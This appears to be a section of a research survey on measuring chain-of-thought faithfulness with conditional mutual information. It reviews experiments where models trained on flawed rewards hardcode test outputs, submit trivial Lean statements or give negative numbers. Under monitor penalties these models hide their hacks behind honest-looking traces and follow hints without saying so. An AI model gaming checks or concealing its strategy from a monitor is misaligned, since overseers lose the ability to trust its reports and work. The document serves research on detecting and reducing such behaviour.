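On solutions to grade-school word problems, uncertainty about content made up 60% of the average entropy of a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Uncertainty about whether a scaffold token came next made up 19%, and uncertainty about which one it would be made up 21%. For GPT-2, an older model that wasn't trained to reason, the content share was 86%. High entropy in a reasoning model's trace may therefore reflect only uncertainty between scaffold tokens such as "so" and "thus".

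Connectives can affect what follows, so ignoring them would also be a mistake. In the distilled model, the choice of connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the next content token. I(O;Z|X) excludes choices that don't affect the final answer, but token entropies alone don't show which choices those are.

Papamichalis and Ruane also tested how much of a trace's value as a predictor comes from restating the answer. They fed models their own traces, with the formally marked final answer removed, and had them answer again. The distilled model got 75.5% of the word problems right. When they also deleted the last sentence and every other statement of the correct answer, its accuracy fell to 41.2%. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the distilled model's accuracy fell from 34.2% to 19.9%. An ordinary instruction-tuned model's accuracy on the word problems fell from 68.8% to 49.5%.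 The share due to copying is uncertain because the deletions also removed some reasoning and missed paraphrased answers, and all the models had 3 billion parameters or fewer.

Label leakage of this kind would also raise the group estimate, since a last line that states the answer can alone account for most of it. Recomputing the estimate without the lines that state the answer would show roughly how much the rest of the trace contributes.

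## What happens when a model is trained to raise it

Label leakage is harder to manage in training than in measurement, because training rewards the model for anything that raises the estimate of I(O;Z|X). Two groups have trained models to connect their traces more closely to their answers. Anwar and colleagues add the estimate to the reward, while Jia and colleagues keep the same reward but change how the model learns from it.

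### Three tasks with flawed rewards

Anwar and colleagues use reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. Each of their three main tasks has a deliberate flaw that lets a response earn the reward without doing the work:

- MBPP is a set of 974 short Python problems. The model sees two tests for each problem and earns the reward if its program passes both. A program that hardcodes the two expected outputs will pass, but will usually fail a third test that the model never sees.
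- BigMath consists of mathematics problems that a small Llama model solved less than 10% of the time. The grader accepts the correct answer or any negative number, and the system prompt hints that negative answers earn more.
- The Lean 4 task is to translate a mathematical statement from English into Lean 4, a language that lets computers check proofs. The model earns the reward if its translation compiles, and a statement that says only "True" compiles. A language model judges separately whether the translation means the same as the original.

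The first two tasks used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the third used a coding version of the same model. Before the MBPP runs, the researchers fine-tuned the model on some hardcoded programs so that it would try both kinds of solution. They trained with each reward three times on MBPP and BigMath and twice on Lean 4, using a different random seed each time.

A response counts as hacking if it passes the flawed check but fails the full one. The monitor, another Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reads the prompt and trace and judges whether the model is hacking. The researchers built their rewards from these terms:

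- The task reward is 1 if the response passes the flawed check and 0 otherwise.
- The monitor reward is higher when the monitor judges that the model isn't hacking.
- The information reward is min(a·Î, b), where Î is the group estimate of I(O;Z|X) divided by the length of the answer. The number a sets the scale and b is a cap. They were 20 and 0.5 on MBPP, 3 and 0.1 on BigMath, and 30 and 1 on Lean 4.
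- The label reward is 1 if the monitor's verdict is correct and −1 if it is wrong. It requires knowing which responses are hacks, so Anwar and colleagues treat it as a reference for how well training could work.

They also trained models on the true reward, which uses the full check and has no other terms.

### What the rewards did

The table gives averages over the last 100 training steps. The last column is the accuracy of someone who reads nothing and always gives the more common verdict. It is calculated from the hacking rate and isn't from the paper.

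| Task and reward | Estimate (nats per token) | Monitor accuracy | Hacking rate | True pass rate | Always the common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP: task | 0.002 | 92% | 96% | 3% | 96% |
| MBPP: task + monitor | 0.004 | 28% | 72% | 25% | 72% |
| MBPP: task + monitor + information | 0.030 | 89% | 12% | 71% | 88% |
| MBPP: task + monitor + label | 0.016 | 94% | 5% | 79% | 95% |
| MBPP: true | 0.015 | 92% | 7% | 78% | 93% |
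| BigMath: task | −0.116 | 32% | 99% | 1% | 99% |
| BigMath: task + monitor | −0.160 | 6% | 97% | 1% | 97% |
| BigMath: task + monitor + information | 0.069 | 94% | 1% | 19% | 99% |
| BigMath: task + monitor + label | −0.010 | 94% | 1% | 26% | 99% |
| BigMath: true | −0.011 | 90% | 3% | 24% | 97% |
| Lean 4: task | 0.019 | 16% | 85% | 14% | 85% |
| Lean 4: task + monitor | 0.023 | 1% | 98% | 1% | 98% |
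| Lean 4: task + monitor + information | 0.059 | 51% | 26% | 23% | 74% |
| Lean 4: task + monitor + label | 0.018 | 81% | 6% | 32% | 94% |
| Lean 4: true | 0.019 | 79% | 7% | 34% | 93% |

On BigMath and Lean 4, monitor accuracy was very low even when the reward had no term for the trace. Adding the monitor reward lowered monitor accuracy on all three tasks. Adding the information reward as well reduced hacking from 72% to 12% on MBPP, from 97% to 1% on BigMath and from 98% to 26% on Lean 4. The models also did much more of the real work.

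The information reward may reduce hacking partly because hacks tend to be generic. A theorem that says only "True" is about equally likely after any of the 16 traces, so it scores close to zero. A real translation is more likely after the trace that led to it than after the others. If this is the reason, the reward would be less effective against hacks that vary as much as honest answers do.

Anwar and colleagues found similar patterns on MBPP with three other models, and when they used a Llama model as the monitor. On BigMath, they adjusted the Llama monitor's instructions until it wrongly flagged 13% of honest responses instead of 53%. With this monitor, hacking stayed low in two of the three runs that used only the task and monitor rewards. In the third, the model ended up hacking on nearly every problem, while hacking stayed near zero in runs that included the information reward. A better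 monitor may therefore prevent some of the same hacking as the information reward, but less reliably.

### Honest answers or open hacks

Judging by the last column of the table, the monitor did worse in 14 of the 15 rows than someone who always gave the more common verdict. The exception is the information reward on MBPP, where it did better by less than one percentage point. (For Lean 4, this assumes that the researchers scored the monitor against the same definition of hacking.) The monitor could still have helped a developer who didn't know the hacking rate, but its high accuracy after training with the information reward comes mainly from the fall in hacking. After that training, a monitor that called every response honest would have been right 88% of the time on MBPP and 99% on BigMath.

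The MBPP figures don't show how many of the remaining hacks the monitor detected from the traces. The model hacked in 11.9% of its responses, and the monitor misclassified 11.1% of all responses. If all of those errors were missed hacks, the monitor caught only 7% of the hacks, and if they were all false alarms, it caught every one. Separate accuracy figures for hacks and honest responses would show which is closer to the truth. Anwar and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on MBPP without the monitor reward. Adding the information reward generally reduced missed hacks, which is some evidence of more disclosure, but it also increased false alarms.

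In their follow-up, Anwar and colleagues describe two ways for training to strengthen the connection between traces and outputs. The model can keep behaving as before and reveal its strategy in the trace, or it can replace one kind of behavior with another. For example, suppose a model behaves in these ways:

| | Before | After revealing its hacks | After replacing its hidden hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
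| Hacks and says so | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Hacks after an honest-looking trace | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Is honest in both trace and output | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Information about hacking (bits) | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Both changes let a monitor classify every output correctly, but one leaves the model hacking 70% of the time, while the other reduces hacking to 10%. The information score is higher for the model that hacks more, because its behavior is closer to an even split between hacking and not hacking. If the model never hacked, the trace would carry no information about hacking.

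A rise in the estimate therefore doesn't show whether the model began to disclose its hacking or replaced it with other behavior. The fall in hacking suggests that replacement accounts for most of the effect in the main experiments. This may be the better outcome for a developer, but it differs from making a model disclose what it does.

Anwar and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini rate, from 0 to 4, how completely each trace explained the answer. Adding the information reward to the task and monitor rewards raised the average rating from 1.67 to 2.60 on MBPP and from 0.97 to 2.47 on Lean 4. On BigMath the average hardly changed, from 3.27 to 3.33, although hacking fell from 97% to 1%. A trace can evidently get a high rating for completeness even when its answer is a hack.

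### Where the estimate and the monitor disagree

On Lean 4, models trained on the task reward and models trained on the true reward both had an estimated conditional mutual information of 0.019, but monitor accuracy was 16% for the first group and 79% for the second. Training on the information reward raised the estimate to 0.059, with a monitor accuracy of 51%. Ranking the models by the estimate would therefore put those trained on the information reward first, even though monitor accuracy was higher for those trained on the true reward.

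On MBPP, the estimate and the monitor's accuracy disagree in the other direction. Training on the task reward alone gave an estimate of 0.002, the lowest on that task, and a monitor accuracy of 92%. These models hacked openly, nearly always by hardcoding the two expected outputs, which were in the prompt. Their programs for a given prompt therefore probably varied little. Because the mutual information cannot exceed H(O|X), this would keep the estimate low even though the traces were easy to monitor.

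On each task, the information reward produced the highest estimate and the label reward produced the highest monitor accuracy, although the two rewards were almost level on BigMath. The label reward is given for correct verdicts about hacking, so it doesn't encourage the model to put more information about the rest of the answer in its chain of thought. On MBPP, the estimate with the label reward was 0.016, about the same as with the true reward.

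The researchers also examined how the estimate and monitor accuracy moved together during training. They smoothed both series, averaged them over the runs and calculated two correlations. The first, Spearman's, compares the rank order of the values over all of training. The second, Pearson's, measures how close the relationship between the two series is to a straight line. They calculated Pearson's correlation over windows of about 500 steps and averaged the results.

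| Task | Rewards | Spearman | Average Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Task + monitor | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| MBPP | Task + monitor + information | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| BigMath | Task + monitor | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| BigMath | Task + monitor + information | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| Lean 4 | Task | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| Lean 4 | Task + monitor | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| Lean 4 | Task + monitor + information | −0.42 | −0.04 |

The high rank correlations on MBPP and BigMath mean that the two series fell together when the reward included the monitor's verdict. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since any two quantities that decline over the same period will have a high rank correlation. The negative estimates on BigMath are also unreliable, for the reasons given earlier.

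Anwar and colleagues take the lower correlations under the information reward as a sign that training kept traces informative despite the monitor reward. That may be right, because monitor accuracy that stays high varies too little to correlate strongly with anything. But a low correlation also makes the estimate a poor guide to monitor accuracy once training targets it. In a repeat of the Lean 4 experiment with Gemma-4-12B, the average estimate rose from 0.036 to 0.060 over training with the information reward, while monitor accuracy fell from 65% to 51%. The reward still helped, since monitor accuracy ended at 2% with only the task and monitor rewards.

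Anwar and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect training to help. Suppose training only adds text to the traces and leaves the existing text and the distribution of answers unchanged. An ideal monitor can ignore the added text, so its log loss can't get worse for any attribute of the answer. If I(O;Z|X) has risen, the monitor must also predict at least one yes/no attribute better than before, though this attribute may not be one that anyone cares about. The proof's assumptions are also far from what happened in these runs, where training changed the answers and could remove text from the traces. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that training may delete information.

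An experiment in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) separates a trace's influence on the output from what it discloses. The base model, without any training on flawed rewards, continued from traces written by two groups of models that had been trained on them. On a task involving length, the two groups' traces led the base model to hack at nearly the same rate, but only one group's traces explicitly stated the flawed reward.

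Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, object that a model can also receive the information reward for information unrelated to the attribute of interest. They instead train the model to disclose the role of material added to a question, such as a suggested answer or pressure to answer wrongly. Their training data pairs each question with a version that contains such an addition. In two of their methods, the model learns from a copy of itself that is given extra guidance and demonstrates how to describe the addition's role. The third method rewards the model based on how language models judge its traces and answers.

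Measuring disclosure is difficult too, because a model may have given the suggested answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer 40% of the time with the suggestion and 10% without. The suggestion caused at least three quarters of the 40%. If a monitor detects the suggestion's influence in 80% of all the suggested answers, it has detected between 73% and 100% of those the suggestion caused. Fu and colleagues report two scores, one for each end of this range. Both generally rose after training aimed directly at disclosure, but for Qwen3.5-4B on logic questions, one training method raised the higher score by 12.5 points and lowered the other by 6.2, so it is unclear whether disclosure improved.

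### Copying the answer into the trace

The obvious way to raise I(O;Z|X) is to write the answer in the trace. Anwar and colleagues looked for this by comparing models trained with the information reward to models trained on the true reward:

| Task | Complete output in trace: true reward | Complete output in trace: information reward | Shares five or more tokens in a row: true reward | Shares five or more tokens in a row: information reward |
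|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 0% | 0% | 9% | 7% |
| BigMath | 84% | 76% | 84% | 74% |
| Lean 4 | 0% | 53% | 8% | 90% |

On BigMath, both kinds of model usually stated the answer at the end of a derivation, as people do. On Lean 4, the share of traces with copying rose from zero to more than half. The researchers then deleted the copied text and had the monitor read the traces again. Its accuracy changed from 88.6% to 87.1% on MBPP, from 99.4% to 99.0% on BigMath, and from 51.2% to 51.6% on Lean 4. They conclude that copying doesn't explain the gains in monitor accuracy.

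That conclusion is sound, but it leaves open whether copying explains the gains in the estimate. The researchers don't report the estimate with the copies removed, and on Lean 4 it could be much lower. In more than half of the Lean 4 traces, the monitor could read the exact statement the model was about to submit, but this didn't make it any more accurate. An ideal monitor would have learned the whole answer from those traces, so this is an elicitation error as defined earlier. The information reward does nothing to reduce that error.

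Anwar and colleagues describe the Lean 4 copies as drafts. The copied text typically began 58% of the way through the trace and ended at 78%, with reasoning before and after it. The models corrected themselves in 4.8% of traces, compared with 0.5% for models trained on the true reward. This supports calling the copies drafts in some traces, but 4.8% is a small share if drafts are meant to be revised. The traces were also about five times as long as those of models trained on the true reward, and about four times as long even without the copies.

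Copying the answer into the trace doesn't always raise the estimate, because the estimate compares each trace with the others in its group. If all 16 traces state the same answer and the model then gives it, every score is zero. Copying helps only when the answers differ and each fits its own trace better than it fits the other traces. The task reward discourages different answers to a mathematics problem with one correct answer. But programs and Lean statements can be worded in many equally correct ways, so they can vary without losing task reward.

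The reward can even favor variety for its own sake. Suppose all 16 programs in a group are correct and 50 tokens long, and each trace determines which of two wordings the program uses. Twelve programs use one wording and four use the other. The common wording scores log(16/12) = 0.29 nats and the rarer one scores log(16/4) = 1.39 nats. With the settings for MBPP, the common wording earns an information reward of 0.12 and the rarer one reaches the cap of 0.5. Training would push the model towards the rarer wording until the two were equally common, without improving the programs or making the traces more useful.

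### Telling the model about the reward

The models in these experiments may not have known what the reward was. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, for 500 steps on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one prompt, they told the model that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. In another, they described the estimate and how a model could exploit it. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each trace showed an intention to game the grading.

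| Reward and prompt | Accuracy | Estimate | Traces that state the answer at least twice | Openly gaming the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information reward, ordinary prompt | 81.6% | 0.051 | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Information reward, told that predictability is rewarded | 91.3% | 0.064 | 55.1% | 0.9% |
| Information reward, told how the estimate works | 90.0% | 0.058 | 26.0% | 1.1% |
| Task reward only, ordinary prompt | 91.4% | 0.039 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
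| Task reward only, told how the estimate works | 89.8% | 0.041 | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The model occasionally mentioned the reward explicitly, once writing that a direct match "yields high MI". Anwar and colleagues conclude that such gaming was rare and made no meaningful difference to the average estimate. They also found that the answers within a group were about equally similar under all three prompts, so the model wasn't making them more varied to increase the reward.

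The table supports a less reassuring reading. Telling the model that the evaluator rewarded predictability raised the estimate by 26% and the share of traces that repeated the answer from 4% to 55%. The judge counted only traces that stated an intention to exploit the grading, so it would have missed a model that restated its answer without comment. The prompt seems to have produced the behavior even though the model seldom said why. This repetition is fairly harmless to a monitor, but it would make estimates from before and after training hard to compare.

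The information reward also doesn't rule out reasoning that only the model that wrote it can read.

### Weighting and cost

Models trained with the information reward were less accurate on all three main tasks than models trained on the true reward. They passed the full check 7 percentage points less often on MBPP, 5 points less often on BigMath and 11 points less often on Lean 4. The flawed task reward could explain part of this, but models trained with the label reward, which was added to the same flawed reward, came within 2 points of the models trained on the true reward or beat them. In the GPT-OSS-120B test, accuracy with the ordinary prompt was 10 points lower with the information reward than with the task reward alone. That gap disappeared when the prompt described what the evaluator rewarded, so it may have been specific to that run.

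Anwar and colleagues also added the information reward to the true reward, without using a monitor during training. This could lower both the true pass rate and monitor accuracy, but choosing a and b carefully avoided most of the decline.

A cap that is too high does more damage. On MBPP, the 3-billion-parameter model's traces became very simple, and many of its outputs were degenerate responses that scored well on the estimate but failed at everything else, even as hacks. Monitor accuracy also fell because the monitor treated such short reasoning as suspicious. Higher caps generally led to shorter responses, probably because dividing the estimate by answer length favors brevity. A cap that was too low failed to prevent hacking in the same model.

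The best settings varied widely. For a distilled DeepSeek model on MBPP, a had to be larger because its estimates were so small. Anwar and colleagues set it to 100, and 1,000 also worked quite well. On BigMath, a setting only slightly different from the main one led to renewed hacking in one of three runs. Having to tune the settings weakens an important advantage of the method, that the reward needs no labels. To find out whether a setting works, a developer has to know how often the model hacks, which requires a full check or labels for at least some responses. Anwar and colleagues had these on every task, but a developer who doesn't know what kind of hack to look for wouldn't have them.

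### Changing the update instead of the reward

Jia and colleagues train their models with an ordinary reward and make no attempt to score the trace. In reinforcement learning, the software first generates and scores responses, then runs them through the model again to work out how to adjust its weights. Jia and colleagues alter only this second stage, in one of four ways:

- The update mask blocks the answer's attention to the prompt while the software recomputes the answer's probability. The model has to learn to produce the answer from the trace.
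- The gradient mask leaves that computation unchanged but blocks the learning signal that would pass back from the answer to the prompt through attention. Training then can't directly strengthen that route.
- CoT Gradient also leaves the computation unchanged, but allows only the tokens of the trace to contribute directly to the changes in the weights.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt in the direction that most increases the training loss, then trains the model with the disturbance in place. This makes direct use of the prompt less dependable.

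They tried all four on the arithmetic problems with a professor's guess that is right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, a one-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to follow wrong guesses and seldom mentioned the guess in its trace. All four changes made it mention the guess substantially more often. A model that always follows the guess gets 75% of the answers right, so overall accuracy is not very informative here. On the problems with a wrong guess, CoT Gradient was clearly more accurate than the other methods, so it also reduced reliance on the guess.

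In the earlier test, which altered the guess in either the prompt or the trace, ordinary training made answers depend increasingly on the prompt. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the trace influenced answers about as much as the prompt did, or more. FACT helped less consistently. These results are stronger evidence than how often a model mentions the guess, since a model could learn to mention a guess without using what it wrote.

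The second task was to repair faulty programs, with a reward for passing tests that the model could see. With every method, Gemma models soon passed nearly all of these tests by writing lookup tables of the expected outputs, while the pass rate on hidden tests leveled off at about 32% for the 4-billion-parameter model. The traces almost never revealed the lookup table after ordinary training or with the gradient mask, but they did so much more often with CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT. The pattern was the same when a language model was the judge and when the experiment was repeated with a 12-billion-parameter model.

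In the last experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary mathematics problems without hints and added wrong hints only in testing. They compared ordinary training with CoT Gradient, because the two masks needed too much computation at this scale. The two resulting models were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. Among the responses that followed a hint, the share whose traces reflected it fell during ordinary training but reached about 90% with CoT Gradient. The model saw no such hints in training, so it can't have learned this behavior specifically for that hint format.

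Jia and colleagues' own scores were mostly consistent with these results. The traces became better predictors of the answer, and the gradient scores shifted from the prompt towards the trace. The gradient scores are less independent evidence, because the methods work by changing how the model learns from its prompt and trace. The disclosure rates and the experiments with altered guesses are stronger evidence.

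### Hacks removed and hacks disclosed

The approach used by Anwar and colleagues sharply reduced hacking in their main experiments, while under the approach used by Jia and colleagues, hacking continued in the code-repair experiments but became visible.

The monitor reward probably explains much of this difference. Anwar and colleagues combined the information reward with a penalty for traces that the monitor flagged as hacking. A model whose trace has to match its program can avoid that penalty only by writing an honest program. Jia and colleagues had no such penalty, so a model could disclose its lookup table and still receive the full reward. If so, the combination of rewards removes hacking, and raising I(O;Z|X) alone might only make it visible.

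The two papers also treat copying differently. On code repair, Jia and colleagues mainly test disclosure by checking whether the trace contains lookup code, which in their examples is a draft of the final program. Anwar and colleagues regard a copy of the output in the trace as possible gaming and delete it before repeating their test. The same text can therefore count as both disclosure and possible gaming. A draft of a lookup table is the evidence a monitor needs, while a draft of an honest program raises the estimate just as much but provides little evidence about cheating. Whether copying is a fault depends on whether it reveals the attribute of interest, which can't be determined from the estimate.

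Jia and colleagues' best result could lower I(O;Z|X). Suppose a model always submits the same lookup table for a given set of visible tests, and now always drafts it in the trace first. The answer never varies, so I(O;Z|X) is zero, however plainly the hack appears in the trace. The information reward therefore wouldn't reward that disclosure.

In the Lean 4 experiments, models trained with the information reward had traces that predicted their answers well, but the monitor still judged only half of the cases correctly. Methods that encourage reliance on the trace, such as CoT Gradient, could have the same problem on tasks where a hack is harder to recognize than a lookup table.

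Jia and colleagues say that earlier information-theoretic training needs a monitor and aims to improve its accuracy. That is true of the label reward, but the information reward uses only the model's own probabilities. They also note that a change in the update could be combined with a change in the reward. An experiment that crossed these two changes, with and without a monitor reward, would show which change reduces hacking and which produces disclosure.

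## Whether dividing the information among reasoning steps helps

A single value of I(O;Z|X) doesn't show which part of the trace carries the information. In the Lean 4 traces, the information could come from the reasoning or from a copied draft of the answer. Two of the earlier toy models both scored one bit, even though the coin-flipper named an answer at random in its opening sentence and then justified it, while the explorer reasoned its way to an answer. If one could divide the total among the steps, all of the coin-flipper's bit would fall on its opening sentence and the explorer's on the steps of its argument.

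### Splitting the total with the chain rule

Divide the trace into steps z₁, z₂ and so on, such as sentences or paragraphs. The chain rule gives

I(O;Z|X) = Σ_i I(O;z_i|X,z_<i)

where z_<i is the text before step i. Each term is the average drop in uncertainty about the answer when someone who has the prompt and the earlier steps reads one more.

Suppose a model answers A or B equally often and writes three steps. The first is a rough estimate, which the answer matches 75% of the time. The second is a calculation, which the answer matches 90% of the time, whatever the estimate was. The third is a stated conclusion, which the answer always matches. Uncertainty about the answer falls from 1 bit to 0.811 after the first step, 0.469 after the second, and zero after the third.

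| Step | Share in the order written (bits) | Information if read alone | Information if read after the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0 |
| Calculation | 0.342 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Conclusion | 0.469 | 1 | 0.469 |

Only the shares taken in the order written add up to one bit. A step's share depends on what comes before it, so counting the conclusion first would give it the whole bit and leave nothing for the estimate or the calculation.

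Steps can also be informative only in combination. Suppose two steps each contain a random yes or no, and the model answers A if they match and B if they differ. The first step gets no credit and the second gets the whole bit, although both matter equally. Partial information decomposition tries to separate the information that several sources share, the information each supplies alone and the information only their combination supplies. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) applies this method to reasoning steps. But the number of terms for combinations grows super-exponentially with the number of sources (*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, 2026), and a long trace can have hundreds of steps.

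One advantage of taking the steps in the order the model wrote them is that conditioning on the earlier text removes any correlation that earlier sentences cause, leaving the effect of the model's random choice of the current step. *Thought Anchors* (2025) estimates something close to this by having a model rewrite its trace from a given sentence onward and comparing the final answers with those it reaches when the sentence is kept. A low value can still mislead if the model would have made the same point later, so Macar and colleagues resampled until a sentence's content stopped reappearing.

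### What step-by-step measurement adds to reading

The best argument for measuring each step's information is that readers are bad at guessing which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen3 models restart 50 times from each step of a trace and counted how often they reached the original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice suspected an error in its setup, in similar words. The first suspicion didn't change the chance of reaching the final answer, but the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. The second therefore added log₂(0.94/0.52) ≈ 0.85 bits of information about that answer.

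In the test traces of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed this chance by more than ten percentage points. Du and colleagues trained other models to identify such steps from the text. Among the 0.5% of steps that these models rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in traces that ended in wrong answers, compared with 8% to 16% in traces that ended in correct ones.

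But a small share doesn't show that a step was unnecessary. A step's share can't exceed the step's entropy, so a calculation that the model always gets right has a share of zero even if the answer depends on it. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar bound and takes it as a reason to remove predictable steps. When the researchers replaced the most predictable 80% of steps with a placeholder, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy stayed at 88.2% on one mathematics benchmark and fell from 63.3% to 56.7% on a harder one. The experiment shows that many predictable steps are dispensable when the rest of the trace is present, but this doesn't follow from the bound.

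### Information about the correct answer

Researchers had already used step-by-step information to find mistakes in reasoning. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, started from the idea that each correct step should make the correct answer easier to predict. If O* is the correct answer, the information gain of step i is

I(O*;z_i|X,z_<i)

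One method trains a second model, called the supervisor, to predict the correct answer from the trace so far, and measures how much the answer's average surprisal falls with each step. This requires correct final answers but no labels for individual steps.

In one test, Llama-3-8B had to calculate 3x, 2y and then 3x + 2y for numbers below 100,000. It got 3x right 80% of the time, 2y 98% and 3x + 2y 42%, and the information gains were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027 respectively. By comparison, a classifier that predicts from the trace so far whether the final answer will be right gave an average prediction of 0.24 at every step, probably because x and y were enough to predict which final answers would be wrong. In another test, GPT-4 wrote word-problem solutions in which every multiplication was wrong. The gain was 0.026 for multiplication and about 1 for each of the other operations.

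The results were less clear on PRM800K, a set of mathematics solutions in which people labeled each step. The average gain was 0.168 for correct steps and 0.058 for incorrect ones. Ton and colleagues' method caught 84% of the incorrect steps but flagged 37% of the correct ones. The classifier caught 55% of the incorrect steps and flagged 18% of the correct ones.

These gains measure usable information rather than Shannon information, which is zero for every step because the prompt already determines the correct answer to an arithmetic problem. The gains therefore depend on the supervisor, and can be low even for a correct step. If the supervisor could add, the sum would give it no new information after it had read 3x and 2y, even if Llama always added correctly. On PRM800K, steps that labelers marked as neutral had an average gain of −0.011, lower than that of incorrect steps.

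More importantly for faithfulness, information about the correct answer is not information about the model's own answer. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives an example. A model is equally likely to give the right or the wrong answer to a question. Its first step makes the right answer either 90% or 10% likely, with equal chances. The model becomes more certain either way, and the step carries 0.368 nats about the answer it will give. But the average change in the log probability of the right answer is

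½ log(0.9/0.5) + ½ log(0.1/0.5) = −0.511 nats

A trace that leads a model confidently to a wrong answer may describe exactly how the model reached that answer. Scoring the trace against the correct answer would count this faithful account as a failure.

Even for the model's own answer, individual steps can have negative scores if the score measures only the fall in entropy. *Think or Not?* (2025) tracked the answer entropy of the reasoning model QwQ-32B and found that it first rose and then fell on ProntoQA, a set of logic questions with two possible answers. The fall in entropy agrees only on average with the KL divergence, which measures how far a step shifts the answer distribution. For example, a step that moves a model from 90/10 to an even split raises the entropy by 0.531 bits, but its KL divergence is 0.737 bits.

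### Comparing the information with the stated argument

Liu and colleagues group steps by their role in the argument instead of by their order. Let S be the steps that the answer rests on according to the written argument, which they call its semantic support, and let R be the rest of the trace. By the chain rule,

I(O;Z|X) = I(O;S|X) + I(O;R|X,S)

They count I(O;S|X), the information from the stated support, as faithful. They count I(O;R|X,S), what the rest of the trace adds, as unfaithful, because it means the model relied on text that its argument doesn't use. The answer's unfaithfulness is the share that comes from outside the support:

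I(O;R|X,S) / I(O;Z|X)

They make the same split for every reasoning step, treating each one as something to predict from the steps before it. Adding up the parts for all the steps and the answer gives a global score.

To find the support, they have the model write numbered steps, each with a subgoal, some reasoning and a result. DeepSeek V4 Pro then reads the problem and solution. For each step and the answer, it lists a minimal set of earlier steps whose results are enough to derive it. The lists form a graph of which steps support which. GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash produced similar graphs from the same solutions, with an average overlap of 0.92 to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

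In one of their examples, the model has to find the area of a circle from its equation. It rearranges the equation, completes the square, finds the radius and calculates the area, 25π, and each step depends only on the one before. The answer's unfaithfulness is almost zero, which is unsurprising because the answer just copies the result of the last step. The global score is 4.7%, but the answer accounts for only about 3% of the information behind it, so the score mostly describes how the steps predict one another.

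The quantities they compute differ from those in the formula. Their models generated text without random sampling, so I(O;Z|X) was zero for every prompt. They compute their scores by deleting steps from the context and measuring how much the model's token probabilities change, rather than by averaging over the steps the model might have written. The scores are therefore closer to a no-trace score divided into two parts.

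### Hidden hints and the two scores

Liu and colleagues tested the scores by giving models private information and telling them not to reveal it. In one condition, an expert endorsed the model's original answer. They expected this to raise the answer's unfaithfulness. In another, the model received an outline of its original solution, which they expected to raise the global score. The averages for Qwen3-30B were as follows:

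| Dataset | Score | No hint | Endorsed answer | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| MATH | Global | 17.7% | 17.2% | 18.9% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Answer | 2.9% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Global | 19.7% | 19.6% | 20.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Answer | 5.5% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Global | 26.0% | 24.2% | 32.8% |

The pattern fits the researchers' predictions, though some of the changes are small. In a third condition, the expert rejected the original answer, and the researchers looked at cases where the model then changed it. They expected both scores to rise. For Qwen3-30B on MATH, the global score went from 21.6% to 21.7%, with standard errors of about three points, which is no evidence of a rise. The effect was much clearer for Ministral-3-8B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Its answer score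 rose from 14.8% to 32.6% and its global score from 22.1% to 32.1%.

The score can rise even when the model relies no more on unstated parts of its trace. An endorsed answer in the prompt makes the answer easier to predict before any reasoning, so the stated support adds less. Suppose the support contributes 3 nats and the rest of the trace contributes 0.1, for a score of 3.2%. If the hint reduces the support's contribution to 1.5 nats and changes nothing else, the score rises to 6.3%. Liu and colleagues report only the ratios for these tests. Reporting the two contributions separately would show whether this happened.

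Fine-tuning models to make each step predictable from its stated support alone barely changed the score. Qwen3-4B's global score on MATH was 17.3% before training, 19.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 19.7% after fine-tuning for faithfulness.

### Whether information from outside the support is unfaithful

Information from outside the stated support may reflect reasoning that the model didn't disclose or a mistake in the graph. In the three-step example, the answer's unfaithfulness is zero if the graph lists the conclusion as the answer's support and 47% if it lists the calculation, even though the model behaves the same way in both cases. Agreement between the three models that made the graphs doesn't rule out mistakes, since they all followed the same instructions and could share the same errors.

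The instructions may cause some errors, because they call for a minimal set of steps. Suppose a model calculates an answer and then checks it by another method. The calculation is enough to derive the answer, so the graph leaves out the check. If the check makes the model more confident, its contribution counts as unfaithful, even though the check appears in the chain of thought.

The score also depends on the format of the trace. Qwen3-30B's answer score on MATH was about 3% with a prescribed format and 9.2% without one. Some of that gap may come from a real difference in reasoning, but it shouldn't be read as a difference in faithfulness alone, because the format also changed.

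*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) compares a graph of the written reasoning with one built from the model's internal circuits. The circuit graph provides separate evidence of what the model used, but a mismatch could come from an error in either graph.

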